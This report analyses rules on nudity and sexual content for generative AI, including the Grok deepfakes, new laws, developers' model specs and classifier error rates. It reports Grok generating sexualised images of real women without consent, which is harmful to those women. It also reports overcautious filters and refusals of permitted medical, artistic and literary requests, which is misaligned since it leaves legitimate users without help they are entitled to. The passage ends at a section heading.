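xAI's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image creation on X to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but paying for a feature doesn't give a user anyone else's consent. The following week X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

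Like Meta's curved-fingers test, the new limit was easy to check but easy to get around. It would also stop a swimwear designer from using a model who had agreed to the picture, even though the model's consent would make it acceptable. A woman who hasn't consented can object to being shown in a leotard as much as in a bikini.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States quickly started investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

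Decisions have taken much longer. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation, and the European Commission had not decided its case by early December. That case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

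### The law in December 2026

American and British law now require platforms to quickly remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such images, including deepfakes, or to threaten to do so. It became law in May 2025 and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing reported images within 48 hours.

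Britain has the same 48-hour limit. On 9 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. By October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) listed the British deadline as applying alongside the American one. India allows platforms only 24 hours after a complaint.

The European Union has no fixed deadline for removal, but it now regulates the systems that make the images. An amendment to its AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, and its ban has applied since 2 December. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Yokota (2026) explains in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that the person must have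 explicitly agreed to that particular generation or alteration. Posting a holiday photograph is not consent to a nude version of it, and labelling the result as fictional makes no difference.

The ban applies to people who use a system to make such material and to companies that supply a system designed for it. It also applies to general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system is covered if such output is reasonably foreseeable and users can reproduce it because the provider lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. A developer can therefore break the law without intending anyone to make these pictures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

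The ban excludes edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity, so brightening a topless beach photograph doesn't violate it. The bikini pictures are a harder case because many of them sexualised women without clearly showing intimate parts or explicit activity. A court could reasonably decide that the ban doesn't cover those. Consent matters under this law only if a picture shows enough nudity or sexual activity, much as it did under Meta's policies for the woman in the tight dress.

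Enforcement will also be difficult, because much of this material is on small sites outside Europe. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. That count includes links based on pages that advertise an undressing app beside a politician's portrait, and on search results for pages that may no longer exist. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites.

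## Which platform precedents fail when a model makes the content itself?

Platforms wrote their nudity exceptions with existing pictures in mind, and a generative model has no such picture to start from. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compares social media and generative AI feature by feature and concludes that they differ mostly in degree, so lessons from one will often apply to the other. That is less true of nudity, because several of the exceptions depend on where a picture came from.

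### News and protest

The exception for newsworthy content transfers worst to generative models. The Vietnam War photograph that Facebook restored was valuable largely because a camera had recorded a real event. If a newspaper asks a model for a photograph of adult prisoners stripped by soldiers in a current war, the model can only invent one, and a realistic image could mislead readers about what happened.

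Part of the exception still applies to generated images, because Meta also allows nudity for reasons other than its value as a record. Its allowance for nudity in the context of genocide or war crimes covers digital imagery as well as photographs, so as worded it includes AI-generated pictures. A museum might reasonably want a drawn reconstruction of a prison camp, for example. The allowance for protest also applies only in part, since a model can draw a poster for a topless march but can't document the march. A developer therefore needs a stricter rule than a platform for anything that could be mistaken for a record, and about the same rule for illustration and comment.

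### Implied consent

The Oversight Board found signs of consent in the pictures of Indigenous women, but the same signs in a generated picture are not evidence that anyone consented. The implications depend on whether the picture depicts a real woman.

An invented adult has no privacy to protect, so the developer doesn't need to consider consent. This is a reason for a looser norm than Meta's, which rests partly on doubts about consent. The norm should be stricter for a real woman, because the developer needs evidence beyond the picture itself that she agreed.

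OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT in 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour, writing as reservoirsamples, described an opt-out list for people who did not want the model to depict them. Such a list treats everyone who hasn't objected as willing. That may be reasonable for a cartoon of a senator at a podium, but a person's silence could not justify generating a nude of them.

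The Oversight Board also wanted Meta to consider whether a picture takes a people's custom out of context, particularly when outsiders share it. This part of the decision carries over well to generative models, which can easily misrepresent a custom by accident, for instance by giving an invented Himba woman jewellery that no Himba woman wears. Most readers would not notice, so a textbook publisher would do better with a photograph of a real Himba woman who had agreed to it.

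### Art, and Twitch's two-day exception

Meta's exception for art covers only physical works, which a museum has often already accepted as art. A picture that a model has just generated has no physical original, and no museum has assessed it. Twitch, the live-streaming site, tried an exception that didn't require a physical work and ended it after two days.

In early December 2023, some women on Twitch chose camera angles that made them appear topless. Some of them were successful and others got banned, and many men were angry about the trend, according to Kotaku's *Twitch Allows 'Artistic Nudity,' Immediately Regrets It*. On 13 December, Twitch responded by rewriting its rules on sexual content. The BBC's *Twitch U-turns on 'artistic nudity' policy* lists what streamers could now show:

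- streams that deliberately highlighted the breasts, buttocks or pelvic region
- body writing on breasts and buttocks
- erotic dances that involved undressing
- fully exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks, if they were drawn, animated or sculpted

Streamers had to label this content, and fictional sex acts remained banned. Twitch said it had a thriving community of artists and that the old rule was "overly punitive and did not reflect the impact of the content", as quoted in Passionfruit's *Twitch Will Now Allow ‘Artistic Nudity’ and Erotic Dances (Updated)*. Quartz reported that Twitch also admitted its earlier policy had disproportionately penalised women.

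Artists on Twitch then complained about the number of AI-generated nudes appearing in the site's art category. On 15 December the chief executive, Dan Clancy, withdrew the permission for artistic nudity. Some streams had broken even the relaxed rules, but Clancy acknowledged that some of the pictures causing concern had followed them. He said that AI can make realistic images and that digital art can be hard to tell from photography. Twitch would now ban real and fictional nudity "regardless of the medium", except in mature-rated games. The new rules on dancing and body painting stayed.

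Clancy's reason doesn't fully explain Twitch's reversal. PC Gamer's *Twitch changes its mind about nude art after just 48 hours* reports that Twitch said its concern was photorealistic images, but that one gaming site had complained about explicit anime and cartoon animals, which nobody would mistake for photographs. Twitch could have banned realistic nudes and kept drawn ones behind a label. Its labels had become more accurate by then, according to Ofcom's *How accurate are Twitch's new content classification labels*, which analysed more than three million streams from March to December 2023.

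Twitch's *Community Guidelines*, as of December 2025, exempt public art and art history teaching. A streamer may show a nude statue in a city square or broadcast from a museum, but may not draw an original nude at home. Twitch ended up close to Meta's position, with an exception that mainly helps people who show existing works.

A developer knows that its own model made a nude image, but whoever receives the image next, such as a Twitch reviewer, has to guess whether it is a photograph. This is a good reason for a stricter norm on realistic nudes, but not for refusing one that looks like a charcoal drawing.

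The medium is also a poor guide to harm. PetaPixel's *Twitch Allowed Nudity Then Immediately Changed Its Mind, Citing AI* (2023) traces the problem to deepfake pornography of real people, but notes that Twitch's ban also covers artistic drawings. A generated nude can be harmless if it depicts no real person, whereas an oil painting can humiliate a real woman. Artists can also use models to make serious work, for example by reworking an old master's painting to comment on how painters have posed women.

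This objection is largely right, but requiring an existing work has two advantages. It gives reviewers an easy way to check that a picture is serious, and it limits supply, because the number of Rubens nudes is fixed while a model can make thousands of new ones in an afternoon. Instead of relying on the first advantage, a developer can check directly for harm by asking whether the picture shows a real person, could pass as a photograph, or is a sexualised depiction. Limiting supply matters much less in a private chat than on a site where artists share a category with everyone else. A developer can therefore reasonably be more permissive towards new art than Meta or Twitch are.

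OpenAI has similarly favored existing works in its rules for text. Its February 2025 rules allowed a model to write erotica only in appropriate contexts but let it transform user-supplied erotica, according to thezvi's summary. A translator could therefore get help with a sex scene from a published novel that the model might not write from scratch.

### Medicine and teaching

Medical and educational purposes carry over much better to generated pictures, because they depend on what a picture can teach, not where it came from. A generated picture may even be better for the clinic's self-examination leaflet, because no patient has to undress for a photographer and the clinic can request pictures of the same symptom on several skin tones. Meta's health exception also covers digital imagery, so the clinic could post the picture on Facebook with a label.

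Accuracy becomes a new problem when a model makes medical images itself. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested five image generators with a request for a person giving birth. Only one produced any pictures, and both were incorrect. Image models have improved a great deal since then, but a generated picture of a symptom may still show something that no disease causes, whereas a photograph shows at least one real case. A developer can allow more nudity in health material if it also sets a stricter standard for anatomical accuracy.

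### A request instead of a post

Someone reviewing a post can read the caption and look at the account. The Oversight Board could tell that the German newspaper had used a picture of the wrong people by comparing the picture with the article. A model receives a request before any caption exists, and the user can add any caption afterwards. That calls for more caution with pictures that are harmful only when misused, such as realistic nudes that a user could pass off as leaked photographs.

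The lack of an audience is a reason for looser rules. According to Appel, usually only one person at a time uses a generative model, and that person asked for the picture. Meta's aim of sparing sensitive viewers therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse an adult's request, unless the model posts its pictures publicly, as Grok did on X.

### When anyone can claim a purpose

If a model accepts requests because of their stated purpose, the stated purpose becomes less reliable. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 requests for a picture of a bare breast, 300 from people working on health material and 700 from people who want something sexual. At first, 200 of the 300 mention a leaflet or a lesson, and so do 35 of the 700, so 85 per cent of the requests that mention one come from people working on health material. Once people learn that mentioning a leaflet works, 290 of the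 300 and 600 of the 700 do so, and that share falls to about a third. The same thing will happen to any phrase that reliably gets a request accepted.

People also lie in captions, writing "breast cancer" on banned pictures to get past Meta's classifier. But a false caption stays on the post, where other users can report it, and the account may be penalized. Stating a false purpose in a request to a model carries no such risk, and the user can keep rewording the request until the model complies.

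Users can lie about why they want an image, which is a reason for a stricter norm, but a developer that demanded proof would turn away most clinics and teachers. It makes more sense to consider what happens if the user is lying. A user who falsely says an image is for a medical leaflet gets a plain, evenly lit picture of an invented woman's breast, and has little reason to lie for that when pornography is free online. If a user falsely claims that a real woman agreed to a nude image of her, the lie harms her. The developer can therefore accept the claim about the leaflet without proof, but not the claim about consent.

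A model can also fit the picture to its stated purpose. For the leaflet, it could draw a neutral pose with arrows pointing to the symptoms. That image would meet an honest clinic's needs, and it would still be only a medical diagram if the requester had lied about the purpose.

### Refusals without appeals

The users who posted the two Himba pictures lost their appeals to Meta but won at the Oversight Board. Someone whose request a model refuses usually has nowhere to appeal. Users can see when a platform has removed their post, but they may not realise that a model has withheld something because, as Appel points out, it will usually give some reply and doesn't necessarily explain a refusal.

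A refusal is also harder to protest than a deletion. The mothers who campaigned against Facebook could show people the photographs it had deleted, but a refused request leaves no picture to show. Outsiders have to run tests to find out what models refuse. Riccio and colleagues sent 161 requests to each of the five generators, which blocked about 24 per cent of the 805 attempts. All five blocked every request containing the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Yet some of them produced nudity when the researchers asked for a new version of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, which suggests the filters were matching keywords.

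Those systems are old, so the figures are not evidence of how often current models refuse. But they show how crude a filter can be without causing the kind of public dispute that changed Facebook's rules.

A user may lose less from a refusal than from a removal, because a refusal deletes nothing they made and they can often find a similar picture elsewhere. Google's image search returned thousands of results for every request in the test. But because users have no appeal to correct mistakes, a developer should lean towards permitting doubtful requests that would harm nobody, and should tell users why it refuses others. Platforms offer little to copy here. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found that only two platforms, Reddit and X, described appeals when discussing the moderation of AI-generated content, and neither said how it handles such content in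 particular.

### Who made the picture

Platforms can blame users for the pictures they post, and the same study found that many hold the people who create and share AI-generated content accountable, rather than the AI systems. A developer can't blame the user as easily, because its own model made the picture from the user's text. The user still chose the subject, but the developer is much closer to being the author than a platform is. This is a strong argument for a stricter norm when a picture would injure someone, and the European ban on non-consensual sexual imagery already holds providers responsible if they lack reasonable safeguards. But it only weakly supports refusing a life-drawing teacher's request for a nude, because there is nothing wrong with being the author of a harmless one.

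Some developers are wary of this role. A post by reservoirsamples argued that employees of AI companies should not be "arbiters of what people should and shouldn't be allowed to create", and warned that companies rarely count what a restriction stops people from making. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but scale does make a large developer's refusals more serious. Readers can find plenty of other novels if one novelist won't write sex scenes, but a large developer's refusal affects everyone who relies on its model.

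### Asking a question or offering another version

Platforms judge finished images, but a generative model can respond to a request with a clarifying question or a less explicit image. In 2024, Microsoft's image generator sometimes responded to Riccio and colleagues by prompting them for a more specific request or blurring the result. These options make a looser norm easier to defend, because the developer no longer has to choose between refusing a request and granting it in full.

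It is more useful to ask which symptoms a picture should show, and whether a labelled drawing would do, than to ask what the picture is for, which only invites a claim the model can't check. A clinic can easily answer the first two questions, and its answers help the model make a better leaflet.

A less explicit version helps only if it serves the purpose. The life-drawing teacher might accept a figure seen from behind. But some symptoms of breast cancer appear on the nipple, so the clinic can't use an image of a covered or blurred breast, and offering only that amounts to refusing its request.

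## What do AI developers' own rules say?

AI developers publish their rules on sexual content in model specifications and usage policies. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the developer can cut off anyone who breaks it. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, warn that people who get around the company's safeguards may lose access.

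Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them. On nudity and sex, developers have had to decide what to ban outright, which contexts make other content acceptable, who may change the default, and how far to explain their rules with examples. They agree almost completely on what to ban outright but differ on the other three questions.

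### The absolute rule on minors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all ban sexual content involving minors, whatever the purpose. The ban in OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 covers fiction as well as real people, and no developer, user or system message can override it (OpenAI, 2025). The model may not translate or summarise such material even when a user supplies it, although it may do so with other content that it would refuse to write.

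OpenAI adds a narrow exception that lets the model discuss the subject in non-graphic educational contexts, including sex education, and in non-graphic personal accounts of abuse. The model should keep a factual tone. A teacher preparing a lesson on how to recognise abuse can therefore get help, and so can an adult survivor writing a statement. Without the exception, a cautious model might refuse both because of the topic alone.

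An absolute ban works well for sexual content involving minors because no clinic or museum needs such content, and an exception for research or art would only give people an excuse to request it. A ban on bare breasts does need exceptions, since it would also block material that clinics and museums use.

Anthropic's constitution makes generating child sexual abuse material one of seven "hard constraints", which Claude must never cross whatever the instructions or arguments. Google and xAI ban it in their usage policies. OpenAI also works on the problem outside the model's own behaviour. It released a detection tool and guidance for developers in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026.

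### How OpenAI's rule on erotica developed

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told the model to avoid content that would be out of place in a professional setting. Such content could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. That was a poor test for nudity, because a picture of a breast would be out of place in a bank but not in a hospital.

OpenAI replaced the test in February 2025. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company presented the revision as a commitment to letting people explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The revision sorted disallowed content into three categories, which OpenAI kept in the October 2025 version:

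| Category | What it contains | Can context make it acceptable? | May the model transform a user's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Dangerous instructions, sensitive personal data | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI allows sensitive content in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where appropriate, and elsewhere mentions educational and medical contexts. The word "other" leaves the list open, which makes this a standard rather than a rule. Meta, by contrast, uses a closed list for the contexts in which it permits nipples.

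OpenAI's rule bans erotica, not nudity. Under Meta's policy, a visible nipple breaks the rule, so the clinic needs an exception for its self-examination leaflet. Under OpenAI's rule it shouldn't need one, because a plain picture of a breast isn't erotica. Nor should the life-drawing teacher, whose purpose is missing from Meta's list. OpenAI's rule, much like YouTube's, starts from sexual purpose. But YouTube lists signs of that purpose, such as the pose and the focus of the shot, while OpenAI lists none and doesn't define erotica.

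### Two examples and what lies between them

OpenAI illustrates the rule with two requests. In the first, a user asks in blunt, everyday words what happens during intercourse and gives no reason for asking. OpenAI wants the model to explain the biology and counts a refusal as a violation. The example is well chosen because a model trained on it should be less likely to treat clinical vocabulary as the sign that a request is allowed.

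In the second example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The recommended answer in May 2024 was a flat refusal, but by October 2025 it was a story that builds sexual tension and leaves out the explicit detail.

The train story is hard to reconcile with the exception for art. The user asked for a short story, which is a form of art, yet OpenAI counts an explicit version as a violation. Perhaps a request has to show some artistic purpose beyond asking for fiction. That would be sensible, because most written erotica is fiction, and an exception for all fiction would cover nearly everything the rule bans. But a novelist who needs a frank sex scene can't tell what would show that purpose. A sentence about the plot might be enough, or the request might have to include the earlier chapters.

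Research raises a similar problem. Science is one of the permitted contexts, but OpenAI's rule on transforming users' text allows no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive content, even for research that seems legitimate. The two rules appear to conflict on whether a model may write fifty erotic passages for a researcher who is testing a filter. OpenAI may mean that the model can be explicit when it explains something scientific but shouldn't produce erotica for use in a study. If so, a third example could have made this clear.

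The rule on transformation is much clearer. The model may translate, summarise or correct text that the user has pasted in, but it may not add explicit material, fill in missing parts, or work from a title or link. An editor can therefore use the model to correct the grammar of a sex scene but not to finish it. OpenAI reasons that the model adds very little risk because the user already has the text and many other tools could do the same job.

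OpenAI's rule on erotica covers text, sound and pictures, but both of the rule's examples are requests for text. A developer has to infer from the general wording how the rule treats a nude in the style of Rubens. In a comment on the rule, OpenAI promises "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge pornography, even if it later allows adults to generate erotica.

### The October 2026 rewrite

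OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI built the new text on five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people actually want, and the others are limiting harm, honesty and openness, respect for people's own choices, and care. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

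This moves OpenAI's explanation closer to Anthropic's, but the rules themselves seem to have changed less. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the same red lines and essentially the same chain of command. None of the headings in that comparison concerns sexual content, which suggests that any change to those rules was not striking.

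The new text has a section on using context such as past chats and memories, which could help a model judge a user's purpose. If a user has spent a month asking about running a breast clinic, that history is better evidence that the leaflet has a medical purpose than a phrase anyone can type. The same guidance could work against a user who once asked for erotica and now wants help with an anatomy lesson. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI tells the model not to overgeneralise from a user's history.

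Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't show a reader what to do in difficult cases. The two older examples on sex have the same fault to some extent. Few people would mistake a biology question for a request for erotica, or doubt that a request for a steamy story is one. Platforms have spent most of their time on the cases in between.

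### Google and xAI

The December 2024 version of Google's usage policy for generative AI bans sexually explicit content, such as content created for pornography or sexual gratification. The policy lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. The first four are the reasons that YouTube, which Google owns, accepts for video.

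In the terms used for platforms, Google's clause is closer to an allowance than an exception, because Google may be lenient but doesn't have to be, even towards a life-drawing teacher who meets the condition. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are somewhat more useful because they describe what the model should produce. Gemini should not generate pornography or erotic content, and Google considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses when it evaluates the output. But Gemini often has to infer the use from a one-line request.

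xAI is the most permissive of the four. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 banned depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner, as well as any sexualisation of children, but it did not ban pornography about invented adults. An artist who wants a nude of an imaginary woman therefore doesn't have to prove that it is art, for the same reason that artists on X don't.

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, described a tighter limit for pictures. In January 2026, during the dispute over Grok's pictures of real women, he posted that with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films on Apple TV, and that the limit would vary with each country's laws. An R rating, which in American cinemas means that anyone under 17 must come with an adult, is at least a familiar benchmark. But film raters judge a bare breast as part of a whole film,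 and a single generated picture has no story around it, so Musk's limit allows the same nudity without the context that led raters to allow it.

xAI drew its line between real and imaginary people, which is the right place for it if the main concern is consent. But the written policy was weak on the bikini pictures of real women that Grok produced, because a bikini picture isn't clearly pornographic.

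### Anthropic's reasons and its firm rules

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has no section on nudity or erotica. Apart from the hard constraint on child abuse material, Claude is supposed to decide such requests by weighing the values at stake, such as creative expression, access to information and the protection of vulnerable people. Anthropic also lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how likely and severe it is, whether it can be undone, how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available, and whether the people who bear the risk have consented to it.

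Anthropic's constitution suggests that when Claude can't check why someone is asking, it should imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be best as a policy for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous, but it can grant others that are harmless enough even if most senders have bad motives.

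This exercise clearly supports writing the clinic's leaflet. Even if most people who ask for a description of a breast self-examination want something sexual, they would get only a dull set of instructions, and the people who need the instructions would get them too. The exercise also clearly counts against writing a sexual story about a named newsreader. Even if most people who asked for it were harmless fans, the others would harm the newsreader, who hasn't agreed to any of it.

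Judgement should matter most for sex scenes in novels, but Anthropic has largely decided the question with a rule. The usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibited customers from creating sexually explicit content, including depictions of sexual intercourse or sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats. The list contained no exception for literature. Read literally, the policy barred customers from requesting a love scene that any high-street bookshop would sell, although the values in Anthropic's constitution seem to favour helping.

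These documents have different purposes, which partly explains the mismatch. The constitution shapes Claude's character and reasoning, while the usage policy lets Anthropic act against a company that builds a pornography service on Claude. A blunt rule is convenient for enforcement because Anthropic doesn't have to argue with the company about literary merit, but the same rule also restricts novelists.

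The two leading specifications, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, differ less on sexual content than in their general approach. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October rewrite may have widened the gap. On sexual content, both companies have one absolute ban, and both discourage erotica. OpenAI's specification includes both its restriction and the exceptions, while someone who wants to know Anthropic's position has to read two documents and guess which one will prevail.

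### Who can change the default

OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority. In the October 2025 version, nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation, only OpenAI can change "system" rules, and developers and users control the levels below those. The rule on minors is at root level, and the rule on erotica is at system level.

This means that neither a company building an app for romance writers nor its users can switch erotica on, even if all the users are adults. By contrast, OpenAI's rule against insulting people is at user level, so anyone can ask the model to make fun of them. A business can still influence how the erotica rule applies, without overriding it, by describing the setting. If a hospital tells the model that the users are urologists, for example, the model has good grounds for treating an explicit question as medical.

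In thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the bans on sexual content involving minors and on erotica are both in a single top level called "platform". By October, OpenAI had split this level in two, with one ban in each. It explained that some rules may need to vary with the product or with characteristics of the user, such as age. The split lets OpenAI use a system message to relax the ban on erotica for some users without changing the ban on sexual content involving minors.

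Anthropic has a looser version of the same arrangement. Businesses can widen or narrow Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the business's limits. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude gives it. But the usage policy bans explicit content for customers, so a business can't legitimately use this freedom to offer erotica.

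### Adult mode

Many users and developers responded to OpenAI's first Model Spec by asking for what the company called a "grown-up mode". OpenAI wrote in the Spec that it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts". In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

OpenAI missed that date, moved the launch to early 2026 and then postponed it again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Staff, outside advisers and investors had objected, and the company's system for estimating users' ages had reportedly classified some minors as adults. In September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica remained in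 place.

Separating minors from adults is difficult because even a low error rate affects many people. If a service had ten million teenage users and its system wrongly classified one in a hundred of them as adults, 100,000 teenagers would get the adult version. OpenAI could reduce such errors by treating anyone whose age is uncertain as a minor, but then more adults would have to prove their age with a document, and some would rather not give one to a company that also stores their erotica.

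Meanwhile, OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with stricter limits on explicit sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). On the same day it revised the Model Spec's principles on how the model should relate to teenagers (OpenAI, 2026, *Model Release Notes*). In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the teen version's safeguards were not working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). That finding covers the product's safeguards in general, but it supports those who doubted that OpenAI was ready to run separate versions for adults and teenagers.

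Adult mode would have helped artists as well as people who want pornography. A novelist who had confirmed her age could have asked for a frank sex scene without showing that it was art. Because OpenAI shelved the plan, she still depends on the exception for artistic contexts and on how the model applies it.

### When the product refuses what the rules allow

Some users say that ChatGPT refuses material that OpenAI's own rules permit. One thread on the company's community forum, titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, demands that OpenAI "Stop Sterilizing Art". A user there writes that ChatGPT told them it would never allow explicit content again, although Altman had just announced the opposite. The user also asks how ChatGPT defines erotica.

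The complaint is weak evidence of how often the model refuses, because people who get what they want don't start threads. ChatGPT's statement about its own future is also very weak evidence, because a model has no information about announcements made after its training unless someone supplies it. But the user's question is fair, and the Model Spec doesn't answer it.

In its account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI says the document usually describes behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so the models people use may not yet follow a newly published permission. Constantin reports that OpenAI also said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version. The company is testing new training methods to close the gap.

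Published rules at least let users identify the problem. The novelist can point to the word "artistic" and ask why the model refused her request, just as the Brazilian breast cancer campaigner could point to Facebook's health exception.

### Meta's internal rulebook for chatbots

The most detailed of these documents is Meta's internal *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a text of more than 200 pages that Reuters described in August 2025. It set out which outputs the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable, mostly through sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

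Some of the examples permitted romantic or sensual conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said those examples were mistaken and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's examples were obviously wrong, even without a subtle theory of context, yet they passed through several departments. Length may partly explain this, because someone approving 200 pages can easily miss a few lines. Secrecy probably mattered more. Mowshowitz published criticisms of OpenAI's new examples five days after they appeared, but people outside Meta could not criticise its examples until Reuters obtained them. Such an error is also more dangerous in a rulebook of examples than in a list of principles, because a trainer who follows the rulebook carefully will teach the model the mistake.

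The standards also covered pictures. If a user asked for the singer Taylor Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, the model could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish to her chest. Meta labelled the topless version unacceptable, which was right because Swift had not chosen to appear in it. Nyome Nicholas-Williams won the right to post a picture of herself in much the same pose on Instagram, but she had chosen to appear in hers.

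The fish example is less useful to the people who have to apply it, because on its own it doesn't show whether Meta objected to the pose or to the use of a real woman's likeness. A trainer who thought the problem was the pose would refuse a harmless picture of an imaginary woman covering her breasts. A trainer who thought it was the likeness would allow that picture but refuse to show Swift in a bikini, which the example doesn't mention.

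## How well can machines tell these contexts apart?

Platforms and developers rely heavily on classifiers to tell health and art from sexual content. Older classifiers mostly detect bodies. Newer ones can read a caption and a written policy. They make fewer mistakes, but they often fail to change their answer when the policy changes.

### From a picture to a decision

To build a nudity classifier, engineers collect many images with labels such as "porn" or "neutral", and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It then gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher score indicating more confidence that the image is pornographic. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every image that scores above it.

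*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examines three classifiers that researchers had used to filter image collections or generated pictures. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".) Two flag any image that scores above 0.7. They would block the clinic's picture for its self-examination leaflet at 0.72 but allow it at 0.68, though the two scores mean almost the same thing. The third came with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It turns a picture into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the numbers for 17 undisclosed concepts. If the picture is too close to any of them, the user gets a black image.

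None of these steps involves purpose, so the same photograph gets the same score in a leaflet and on a pornographic site. The earliest systems measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method could misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. Later systems learn subtler patterns, but they still learn whatever best separates the labelled images. If almost every bare breast in the training images has the label "porn", a bare breast strongly predicts that label, and the program gains very little by learning what a leaflet looks like.

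### Why most flagged images can be innocent

As an invented example, suppose a platform checks one million images, of which 1 per cent are sexual, and its classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of the sexual images and 95 per cent of the others. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 sexual images and 49,500 of the 990,000 others. Only about 16 per cent of the 59,000 flagged images are sexual.

The platform can raise the threshold for flagging an image. Suppose the classifier then catches 80 per cent of the sexual images and correctly passes 99 per cent of the others. It flags 8,000 sexual images and 9,900 others, so about 45 per cent of its flags are correct. But it misses 2,000 sexual images, up from 500. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

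The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the pictures being checked are sexual. If half the pictures that an image generator makes are sexual, 95 per cent of the original classifier's flags are correct. A developer therefore can't tell from a platform's experience how many innocent pictures the same filter will block in its own product.

As with Meta's breast cancer posts, high overall accuracy can hide complete failure on the cases the exceptions are meant for. Suppose 5,000 of the 990,000 non-sexual images are medical or artistic nudes. The classifier could wrongly flag all 5,000 and still classify 95 per cent of the non-sexual images correctly, because most of them show things like dogs and food.

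### Artistic nudes

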